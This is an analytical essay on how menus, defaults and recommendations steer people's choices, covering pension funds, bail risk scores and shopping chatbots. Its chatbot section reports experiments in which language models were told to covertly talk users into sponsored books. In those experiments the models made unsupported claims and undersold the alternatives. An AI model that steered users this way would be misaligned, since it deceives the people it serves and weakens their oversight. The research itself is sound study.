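Shorter menus may be easier to choose from, but someone has to decide which options to leave out. In 2001, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler described an experiment that shows how much a menu's contents can matter. University employees divided their retirement contributions between two funds. One group had a stock fund and a bond fund. A second had the stock fund and a "balanced" fund, which was half stocks and half bonds. A third had the bond fund and the balanced fund.

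| Funds on offer | Share in stocks if people split their money evenly | Average share people put in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks and bonds | 50% | 54% |
| Stocks and balanced | 75% | 73% |
| Bonds and balanced | 25% | 35% |

The averages are close to what an even split would produce. Many people seem to have divided their money between whatever was on offer, without working out how much would end up in stocks. The share in stocks differed by 38 percentage points between the second and third menus, although neither had a default or a recommendation.

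Some of the 38 points reflect the limits of the menus rather than poor judgement. Even a cautious saver offered the second menu, stocks and balanced funds, had to hold at least half their money in stocks, and even a bold saver offered the third, bonds and balanced funds, could hold no more than half. The menus ruled out some mixes and also encouraged an even split between the funds on offer.

The second effect may be weaker with the longer menus of real pension plans. Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang later examined the records of more than half a million savers in over 600 American plans. Savers typically used three or four funds, however many the plan offered, and tended to divide their money evenly among them. But the share of stock funds on the menu had little effect on how much they put into stocks. Apparently, savers with enough funds to choose from could pick a few that suited them and then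 split their money.

An AI planner often has a much longer list to cut down. Suppose it can put together 5,000 versions of a trip from London to Milan, 2,000 of them by train, but shows the traveller only three, all by plane. A researcher shuffles the order of the three, moves the "recommended" label from one to another and removes any default. People still pick the same flights, because they compare prices and times carefully and take the one that suits them best. The measured steering effect is zero and every traveller makes an active choice, but nobody goes by train. If 45% of travellers would have chosen a train journey when a different planner included one, the first planner's selection lowered the share going by train by 45 percentage points. No test of order or defaults within its menu could have detected this.

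Measuring this influence requires a different experiment, one that randomly assigns people different menus. The menus may have no plans in common, so the researcher has to compare a feature of the final choices, such as the share who travel by train or the average amount spent. Benartzi and Thaler compared the share of savings that people put in stocks. Such a comparison shows how much the selection matters, but not which menu is better, because that depends on what people would have chosen from the full list, which nobody can read.

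A planner can also recommend an option without labelling it, through the alternatives it selects. If it offers one good hotel and two that cost more for a worse room, almost everyone will choose the good one, for sound reasons. The approval log will record an active choice among three options, but the planner largely settled that choice when it picked the other two. Drexler's proposal has a related gap, because even an adviser with no reason to manipulate the client must decide which few mixes of cost, benefit and risk to show.

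Travellers can ask the planner for something it didn't list, which savers in a pension plan can't easily do. A traveller who dislikes flying will ask about trains, but someone who has never thought of going to Milan by train may reasonably take the three flights as a fair sample of what is possible. The planner therefore has the most influence over people who use it to find out what their options are. But a planner is useful mostly because it leaves options out, since a traveller shown all 5,000 trips would have to rely on some ranking of them anyway.

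### Complexity and passive choice

Long menus may also make people more likely to keep a default. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical decisions, some of which described one option as the existing arrangement. In one, people imagined investing an inheritance, which in some versions was already invested in a particular way. People favoured the existing arrangement, and favoured it more strongly relative to the other options when there were more alternatives. The bias was weaker when they strongly preferred one of the options.

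Mark Dean, Özgür Kıbrıs and Yusufcan Masatlioglu proposed in 2017 that the bias grows with the menu because people always notice the default but consider only some of the alternatives. A longer list makes them more likely to miss the one they would have preferred, much as people pass over good hotels in a ranking because they never look at them. In their laboratory experiments, people also kept the default more often when the menu was larger. A simple liking for the existing arrangement can't explain this, because someone who would give up the default for plan B when those are the only two options has no reason to go back to it when plans C and D are added.

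An option can also be hard to judge even when the menu is short. *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives* (Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues, 2021), an early version of *Defaults and cognitive effort* (2023), used the insurance experiment mentioned earlier to test whether people keep defaults to avoid the effort of judging options. The 202 students could see only ten squares in a grid of 100 coloured squares. The computer would draw one square at random, and four of the five colours meant a loss. Students could insure against none, some or all of those four colours, at prices that depended on the ten visible squares. The default was no insurance for some students and full insurance for others.

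When students could move on as soon as they liked, those with the no-insurance default insured 2.07 colours on average and those with the full-insurance default insured 2.57. A four-colour difference in the default therefore changed the average choice by half a colour, a pass-through of about an eighth, which is close to the 15% and 16% in the experiments on saving rates. Students took only 16 seconds per decision on average. Among students who had to wait 45 seconds on each screen, the averages were almost the same, at 2.33 colours with the no-insurance default and 2.26 with the full-insurance default.

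The groups of 44 to 62 students were too small to rule out a modest effect that survives the delay. A fixed wait also reduces the time saved by deciding quickly, but it doesn't make the problem any simpler. The result is relevant to an AI planner that interrupts someone during other work. Accepting the proposal is the fastest way for a user to get back to what they were doing, and a forced pause would remove that advantage.

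Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024), in *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, varied the difficulty of the choice directly. Their 840 participants had 60 seconds in each round to divide between a memory game and an arithmetic problem, and earned money from both. The problem asked which of five sums was the largest, with one answer preselected. In the basic version, each sum had four numbers and the preselected answer was right 20% of the time, no better than chance. A second group had sums of two numbers each. A third had the original sums but a default that was right 80% of the time. Participants knew how reliable their default was.

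| | Basic version | Simpler sums | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default is right | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Participants' final answer is right | 73.6% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| Change in time spent on the sums | – | −39% | −26% |

Simplifying the sums cut the share of cases in which people ignored the problem from 16% to 8%, and people who had spent a long time on it needed less. Both changes also raised earnings from the memory game by about 22%, because participants had more time for it. Relying on a good default therefore benefited participants, just as trusting an AI's travel bookings gives a manager more time for other work.

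The better default also made people check less, and a rough calculation suggests that they corrected a smaller share of its errors. If participants never replaced a right default with a wrong answer, they corrected about 67% of the wrong defaults in the basic version to reach 73.6% right overall. With the better default, 80% of answers were right from the start and 87% at the end, so they corrected only 35% of the wrong ones. This second estimate is sensitive to the assumption, and rises to 47% if participants replaced even 3% of the right defaults with wrong answers. Still, a decline makes sense because there is less to gain from checking an answer that is usually right. A more reliable AI planner may likewise make fewer mistakes while users catch a smaller share of them.

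These experiments support the idea that complexity makes passive choice more common, both when the menu is long and when each option takes effort to judge. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because a sum with four numbers is far simpler than a plan to move a company's records to a new database, and the students lost little if they guessed wrong. Someone judging a real plan may also ask questions, call in an expert or put off the decision, which these experiments didn't allow.

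These findings suggest that making plans easier to compare could protect people better than offering more of them. Whether that works depends on what the simplification leaves out. Altmann and colleagues made their problem easier by adding up three of the four numbers in each sum, which didn't change the right answer. An AI that condenses a forty-page building plan into a paragraph has to choose what the client needs to know, and the client can't check that choice by reading the paragraph.

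## Bail judges and risk scores: recommendations to professionals

A bail judge's decision has high stakes, mostly for the defendant. In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Professionals choose for other people, often many times a week, and may have to answer for what happens next, so they might treat a recommendation differently from people picking a pension or a hotel for themselves.

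After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. A separate rule may turn the score into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore. The recommendation depends on both the score and how much risk the people who wrote the rule will accept, so two states could use identical scores and recommend opposite decisions for the same person.

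From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky calculated its risk score from a checklist of 12 questions. A defendant with another case pending got seven points, and a missed court date, earlier misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug abuse added two points each. A defendant with all four scored 13, the top of the "moderate" range, and one more point, for an old felony conviction, made the defendant "high" risk. Within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer phoned the judge and described the case, giving the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within minutes.

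In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. Following the recommendation would have been a big change, because 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases.

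### Separating the recommendation from the score

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so a change in judges' decisions could come from either. Kentucky introduced the scores first, which let Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolate the effect of the recommendation using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The law that introduced the recommendations also directed police to stop making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

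The simplest comparison uses high-risk cases as a control group, because the recommendation for them didn't change. Relative to those cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, in low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright describes this as a 50% increase. We can also express the rise as a share of the cases in which judges would otherwise have required money, which is closer to the share of followers in the simple model of steering. The two measures give opposite impressions of where the law had most influence.

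| Cases | Released without money bail before the law | Rise in percentage points | Rise relative to the starting rate | Share of money-bail decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 | about 50% | 22% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 | about 25% | 37% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 | about 60% | 12% |

Relative to the starting rate, the law had the largest effect on defendants who scored just below the high-risk cutoff. But among defendants with no points, it changed a larger share of the decisions it could change. Judges apparently deferred more readily when they had less reason to expect trouble.

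Albright's second comparison uses only cases near the line between 13 and 14 points. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to grant release without money bail to defendants just below the line than to those just above it. Judges heard that the defendants below the line were "moderate" risk instead of "high", and fewer of these defendants had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is Albright's first estimate of what the recommendation added at the line, where only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

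That estimate may be too high, because the law also required discussion of the risk level. If some judges had never asked about it before, part of the 6.2 points comes from hearing the prediction rather than from the recommendation. Albright estimated how much by using the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The low-risk label raised lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label affected judges equally whenever they used it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

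Newly informed judges therefore account for at most 20% of the label's effect at the higher line. That effect can't exceed 8.1 points, so their share is at most 1.6 points. Subtracting 1.6 from 6.2 leaves 4.6, so the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%, among these borderline cases.

This range is less certain than it looks, because the data from before the law cover less than three months, the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could be due to chance, and the calculation treats both figures as exact. A simpler check is more persuasive. Judges learn almost nothing new from a "low risk" label for people arrested for a misdemeanour who scored zero, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from 66%. Some judges may have been responding to the law's general aim of reducing the jail population, but it is hard to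 see how better predictions could explain that rise.

Other evidence suggests that official recommendations matter even when they are wrong. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on American cases where someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences judges gave.

### The cost of being wrong

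Albright's explanation is that the law made lenient mistakes cheaper for judges. In the model, a judge compares two expected costs.

- Money bail costs the judge *P*(detained) × *c*(detained), the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the criticism that detention would bring.
- Release without money bail costs *P*(misconduct) × *c*(misconduct), the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again multiplied by the criticism for having been lenient.

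Suppose setting money bail carries an expected penalty of 2 for the judge, and a lenient decision that goes wrong carries a penalty of 20. The judge then releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 10%. If the legislature recommends release and takes half the blame for a mistake, the judge's penalty for it falls to 10, and the limit rises to 20%. The judge releases more people without changing any prediction about them.

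Judges are also more likely to be blamed for wrongly releasing a defendant than for wrongly jailing one, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but can't tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. This gives judges who want to avoid criticism a reason to be harsh, which a lenient recommendation partly offsets.

The Kentucky results count against the idea that recommendations only supply information, because that theory predicts no change when judges already know the risk level. But the results don't show that blame was the reason for the change. Judges may have taken the recommendation as guidance on how much risk the state would accept, or felt they ought to respect a law. Disagreeing also took a little more effort because judges had to give a reason. In another version of the abstract, Albright attributes the results more broadly to a change in "the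 cost of certain decisions", which is compatible with some of these explanations.

Some separate evidence concerns blame. Albright mentions judges in New York who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man whom Milwaukee prosecutors had treated leniently killed someone, critics pointed out that his low bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterward. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

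The election result fits the blame theory, but ordinary caution could also explain it, because detaining a high-risk defendant is politically safer with or without a recommendation. A better test would be whether judges near an election also become more willing to follow recommendations to *release*.

### Fading in Kentucky, and a trial in Wisconsin

Megan Stevenson had already studied the same Kentucky law, using more than a million criminal cases. According to her abstract in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly. These changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020), citing her work, reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and that more than half of that gain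 had disappeared by early 2016.

This is consistent with Albright, whose data end in 2013. The early effect was large and later shrank, as with pension defaults. Pension savers gradually revised their own earlier choices, whereas Kentucky's judges went back to treating new defendants more as they had before. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased, so judges may have seen lenient decisions lead to these outcomes. But Kentucky replaced the checklist in 2013, which may explain some of the decline.

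Judges also varied widely around the average. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia did little to reduce incarceration, even though the tools clearly recommended less of it for many defendants. Some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others, so a defendant's chance of benefiting from them depended heavily on which judge handled the case.

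A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came closer to a laboratory experiment. For 30 months from 2017, court staff numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout only if the last digit was even. It showed the defendant's risk scores, the criminal history and age used to calculate them, and an overall recommendation. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's home, job and family.

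*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) found that the risk-score printout had little overall effect on judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) found that the recommendations didn't make judges' decisions about whether to require cash bail more accurate.

Several differences could explain why Kentucky's recommendation had a larger effect than Dane County's. It contradicted what judges were doing in most cases, so it had more decisions to change. It also came from the legislature, which could share the blame. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for departing from it, while a Dane County judge could ignore the printout. The Dane County trial tested the score and the recommendation together, so it can't separate their effects.

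A small average effect can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a tool recommends cash bail for some people and release for others, a judge who follows it more often may still release the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compare each recommendation with the judge's decision, in cases where the judge saw the recommendation and in cases where the judge didn't.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate several judges, and showed that the judges' biases and the trial's design can change the measured effect of risk scores. For instance, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases might learn to guess them in the other half, which would make the scores look less influential than they were.

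### What override rates can show

Outside trials like this one, the available figure is often an override rate, the share of cases in which an official departs from the tool. Some of these rates are very low. Catalonia's prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves or break the terms of their leave. A Catalan justice official told AlgorithmWatch that the staff who validate the results agree with them in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

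Spanish police use another system, VioGén, to assess the risk that a woman will suffer further domestic violence. Officials say the police accept about 95% of its scores, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study.

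Poland's job centres used a questionnaire from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to training and other help. Caseworkers could change the result, but did so in fewer than 4% of cases. In Canadian prisons, by contrast, prisoners' final security level matches the rating scale's result 75% of the time, according to a statement in the parliamentary record (openparliament.ca, 2023).

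| Tool | What officials decide | Decisions that match the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling questionnaire | Help for an unemployed person | over 96% |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | A prisoner's risk level | 95% or more |
| VioGén, Spain | A woman's risk of further abuse | about 95% |
| Custody rating scale, Canada | A prisoner's security level | 75% |

Like any approval rate, the figures in the table mix steering with agreement, so they don't rank the tools by how far each one steers its users. The official audit of RisCanvi, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), shows how easily a tool and its user can agree. Most assessments come out as low risk, and most of the events they predict are rare. Only 1.6% of assessments, for example, preceded an incident of self-harm within six months. If a tool and a psychologist each independently rated a random 90% of prisoners as low risk, they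 would still agree 82% of the time.

Staff also supply much of the information that these tools use. Polish caseworkers filled in 16 of the 24 answers, and sometimes chose answers to place someone in the group they wanted. The computer then recorded them as agreeing with a result they had in effect picked, so the low override rate hides their influence on the tool and doesn't show that the tool influenced them.

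Kentucky shows the opposite problem. The law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail from 31% to about 46%, so it changed about one decision in seven. But judges still rejected the recommendation more than half the time, and someone who looked only at the overrides would wrongly conclude that they were ignoring it.

To separate steering from agreement, a researcher needs to know what officials would have done without the tool. A prison service could have staff write down their own rating for a random sample of prisoners before they see the tool's. If staff ratings match the tool's 93% of the time before they see it and 95% afterwards, the tool has little influence. If the match rises from 70% to 95%, it has a lot.

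One experiment with a version of RisCanvi came close to this. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, then showed some of them the tool's prediction and let them revise their own. The participants included professionals who use RisCanvi at work. People moved their predictions towards the tool's and became slightly more accurate. No prisoner's future depended on the answers. Someone who has already made a prediction may also resist the tool more than someone who sees its result first.

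Low override rates still matter for safety, because a tool's mistakes take effect unless someone overrides them. Spanish judges reviewed 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and in 55 of them the score had been negligible or low. Officers often lacked a correct warning, but the deaths don't show that they would have judged the risk correctly without the score. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government later overhauled the system.

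### Expertise, accountability, repetition and blame

Expertise should make professionals less likely to follow a recommendation, since they have more knowledge of their own to weigh against it. In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss describes judges' resistance to a tool that predicts reoffending, and criticises researchers who assume without evidence that officials follow such tools uncritically. But in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random.

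Bail decisions are hard to learn from, which may be part of the reason. A judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes but never finds out which jailed defendants would have committed no crimes if released. Similarly, an engineer who rejects an AI's bridge design can't find out how it would have performed, because nobody builds it.

Accountability usually pushes officials towards accepting a recommendation when they must explain only their disagreements with it. Polish caseworkers, for example, had to justify changing the computer's result but not accepting it. Officials who had to explain both would have less reason to accept by default. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same caseworkers, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on whether staff correct the tool, as well as the mental shortcuts that most earlier research had emphasised.

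Repetition can weaken or strengthen a recommendation's influence. Kentucky's judges heard the same recommendation in case after case and increasingly went back to their own habits, perhaps because they had never agreed with it. When a tool is usually right, repetition may instead turn checking into a formality, including for programmers who approve a coding agent's actions all day. Professionals can also learn when a score is useful to them. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed American judges and describes how they use pretrial scores selectively. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports a decision already made will seem to follow it more than they do.

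Professionals are more likely to follow a recommendation when doing so protects them from blame. This applies most clearly to cautious recommendations, since an official who overrides a "high risk" warning will look reckless if something goes wrong. Albright cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting a person go after a tool had rated them high risk. Martínez Cristóbal likewise argues, in an article on the Spanish risk assessment tools VioGén and RisCanvi, that institutional pressure for caution leads officials to set aside their own judgement. For a lenient recommendation, the protection depends on whether someone else will accept part of the blame, as Kentucky's legislature arguably did.

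Many governments rely on officials' power to override algorithms as the main protection against bad ones. Green (2021) criticises this policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The power protects little if using it is the riskiest thing an official can do. The same applies to a manager who approves an AI planner's proposals. If the company accepts "the AI recommended it" as an excuse for a failed project, but the manager bears the risk of overriding the AI personally, the manager has a reason to accept plans that look second-best.

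## Shopping chatbots: placing a product first compared with arguing for it

Under Kentucky's law, the recommendation to release a defendant came without an argument about that particular defendant. A chatbot can argue for its recommendation, fit the argument to what the user has just said, and answer objections. An experiment on book buying separates the effect of arguing for a product from the effect of listing it first.

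### A place at the top and a sales pitch

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored".

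One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five language models, three of them American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). It looked up five books at a time and showed them in a row that users could swipe through, with the sponsored book first. There were four versions of the chatbot:

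- The placement version used the catalogue's own descriptions, so coming first was the sponsored book's only advantage.
- The persuasion version had instructions to talk users into choosing the sponsored book.
- The labelled version had the same instructions, but participants got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
- The hidden version had instructions to persuade users without letting them notice.

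A lottery picked the sponsored books, so popular titles were as likely as obscure ones to be sponsored. If promotion had no effect, people would therefore choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, whatever their tastes.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Points above chance | Estimated share who followed the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.4 | 3% |
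| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 6.8 | 9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 52% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.5 | 44% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 | 26% |

The last column applies the simple model of steering to five options. The model assumes that a share *r* of people follow the promotion and the rest ignore it. Those who ignore it still pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the total share who pick one is *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.2. Setting this equal to 61.2% gives an *r* of about 52%. If some people deliberately avoided the promoted books, the true share of followers was higher.

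The result for the search page could easily be due to chance. First place in the chatbot's row had a small effect, perhaps because looking through five books takes little effort. Adding an argument raised the share choosing a sponsored book by another 34.4 percentage points, plus or minus about nine. The five models gave similar results, but each version had only about 80 people per model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between them.

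The small position effects on ballots and hotel lists may therefore understate how far a conversational planner can steer people, because those lists have no commentary and a planner usually explains why it prefers one plan. A company that shuffled the order of its AI's plans but left the commentary unchanged would measure only the smaller effect of position. To measure the larger effect of argument, it would need to vary which plan the AI argues for.

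### What the chatbots wrote

Salvi and colleagues had three other language models label the tactics in each book description, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. In the persuasion version, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and hardly ever for the others. They were also more likely to link sponsored books than other books to the reader's stated tastes, by 65 percentage points, and to make impressive claims about them that the catalogue didn't support, by 43 points. Claims that the catalogue contradicted were rare.

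The chatbots also undersold the other books. They were 55 points more likely to add caveats or warnings to these than to the sponsored book, and 42 points more likely to give them flat, minimal descriptions. The sponsored book's description was 67 words longer on average.

Underselling the alternatives predicted whether people chose the sponsored book better than praising the sponsored book did. With other tactics held constant, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to every book except that one than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the reader's tastes. Superlatives made no detectable difference, but they were so common that their use varied too little to study well. These results are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics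 and may have written differently for readers who were already easier to persuade.

An AI planner could have a similar effect without any motive to sell. If it writes a page about the plan it rates highest and one sentence about each of the others, it gives the user few reasons to choose them. A planner can also determine the user's choice by offering weak alternatives, and the shopping chatbots seem to have done something similar by making ordinary alternatives look weak.

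When the chatbots had to hide their intent, they treated the books more evenly. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the extra length fell from 67 words to 29. Salvi and colleagues estimate that changes in tactics account for 57% of the drop in sponsored choices between the persuasion version and the hidden one.

### Labels, warnings and who noticed

The "Sponsored" label and the warning together lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so disclosure may have reduced the effect somewhat, but most of it remained. The comparison is also slightly weaker evidence than a single randomised experiment would give, because the labelled and hidden versions ran in February and the others in January.

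One likely reason for the small effect is that the label didn't change the argument. Readers still saw a long, enthusiastic description of one book and short, lukewarm descriptions of the rest. The chatbots even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality in some conversations.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. They could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, told them which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar.

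| Version | Noticed bias | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation | Keepers who then took the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 8% |
| Placement only | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 11% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 17% |
| Label and warning | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Hidden persuasion | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 16% |

Some reports of bias were probably guesses. Among people who reported bias on the search page, only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, close to the 20% expected by chance. The 14.6% for hidden persuasion is therefore hard to distinguish from background suspicion. In the persuasion version, 80% of the books named were sponsored, so people who noticed something could usually identify it correctly.

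Even with a warning and visible labels, 60% of people reported no bias. They probably didn't all miss both. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that open promotion doesn't count as bias, in which case the survey undercounts the people who knew what the chatbot was doing.

### Persuaded or misled

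About 36% of participants kept their book, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because those who had only gone along with a suggestion would have been more willing to take the dollar. That is a reasonable argument against superficial agreement, but it doesn't show that the chatbots' claims were sound, since someone who believes an exaggerated description will also want to keep the book. Participants' ratings of how well the book suited them were similar across versions, but they gave those ratings before reading it.

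The choice after the explanation is a better test, because by then people knew which books the chatbot had promoted. The share keeping the book fell by about five points in each of the three versions with persuasion. The drop looks small partly because most people had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book in the persuasion version, about one in six (26) now gave it up, compared with one in thirteen on the search page. Some of the 152 had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored, so they had less reason to reconsider.

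Most people who had kept their book still stood by that choice, which suggests that they didn't feel badly misled. But people can learn that a book is sponsored without learning which claims about it were exaggerated, or which warnings about the other books were unfair. Also, someone who now wished they had picked a different novel could only keep the first or take a dollar, and might well have kept it. Letting people choose again from the catalogue would have shown more clearly how many regretted their choice.

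The steering probably did little harm here. The chatbot found five books that matched the reader's request, and the one it promoted was chosen at random, so the sponsored book was on average as good a match as the others. Readers who followed the recommendation mostly lost the chance to pick their own favourite of the five. The same persuasion could do much more harm if the chatbot promoted a seller's most profitable product instead of a random one.

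### Two products and a T-shirt budget

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect from an earlier experiment with two products and a hypothetical purchase. An assistant based on GPT-4, instructed not to lie, asked people what they wanted and then subtly steered them towards one of the products. Reversing the direction of the steering shifted choices by about 36 percentage points. The closest comparison in the book experiment is the hidden version, at 26 points.

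In this experiment, 61% of participants noticed the steering. It still had a significant effect on them, though a weaker one than on the 39% who didn't notice, so awareness gave at most partial protection. Even partial protection is uncertain, because people who already disliked the promoted product may have been more likely to notice the steering. Participants may have noticed it much more often than in the book experiment because the assistant had only two products to discuss, so the favoured one was easier to spot. Every participant got an argument, so the experiment can't show how much the argument added to the effect of placement alone.

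Chatbots can also affect how much people spend. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. A control group used standard online search, while the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive items. People with AI help spent more, and those with the customised version spent over a euro more on average than the control group. The items they bought had no higher user ratings on Amazon, although ratings are a crude measure of quality.

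The AI users also reported lower trust and found the task harder than the control group, yet they spent more. So scepticism about a chatbot doesn't necessarily stop it from influencing a purchase. Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to sell, so a sales pitch can't fully explain the effect. Zac and Gal attribute part of it to which products were shown, because Amazon's search favours best sellers and the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more.

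### Real shoppers and rejected suggestions

Outside the laboratory, recommendations also seem to matter more than listing order. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their later browsing. For people with no recent sign of interest in a brand, they compared the week after an AI answer with earlier weeks.

| Behaviour in the following week | Rise after a recommendation | Rise after a neutral mention |
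|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 4.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Visited the brand's website | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

The order in which an answer mentioned brands made no reliable difference. Part of the gap between recommendations and mentions probably reflects what people asked, since someone who asks which watch to buy gets recommendations and is also closer to buying one. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how AI assistants affect brands, and they don't disclose how many people they followed.

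Most AI product suggestions don't lead to a visit to the product's page within a day. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) studied answers that named a specific product at one of twenty large online retailers, focusing on shoppers who hadn't visited that store in the past week. Within a day, 2.07% of the answers led to such a visit, about a hundred times the rate of 0.02% in earlier weeks.

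The influence looks much larger among people who did go shopping. On days when they opened a product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own AI answer. When Iannelli and Ai swapped in a similar answer that someone else had received, the match rate fell to 1.5%. The two findings are compatible because a chatbot can have little effect on whether people shop and a large effect on which product they look at. Everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, so its 61.2% reflects only the second effect. The browsing data record visits, and people may look at a product without buying it.

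A high rejection rate, like a low approval rate, is compatible with strong steering. In the book experiment, people turned down at least 80% of the books the chatbot showed them, including in the version where about half followed the promotion. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested. This is further evidence that shoppers resist AI advice, but it is one figure in a news report, and its meaning depends on how the researchers defined a rejection, such as whether a shopper who asks for five laptops and buys one has rejected four.

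Surveys suggest shoppers see themselves as cautious. According to CX Today's *Why Brand Trust Matters More When AI Makes the Purchases*, only 14% of shoppers in a survey of 4,250 American and European consumers said they simply follow the AI's top recommendation. Gartner (2026) found that at most 11% of Americans would let AI make purchase decisions for them, even for cheap household goods. These answers are weak evidence against steering, because someone who doesn't notice a chatbot's influence will say they decided for themselves.

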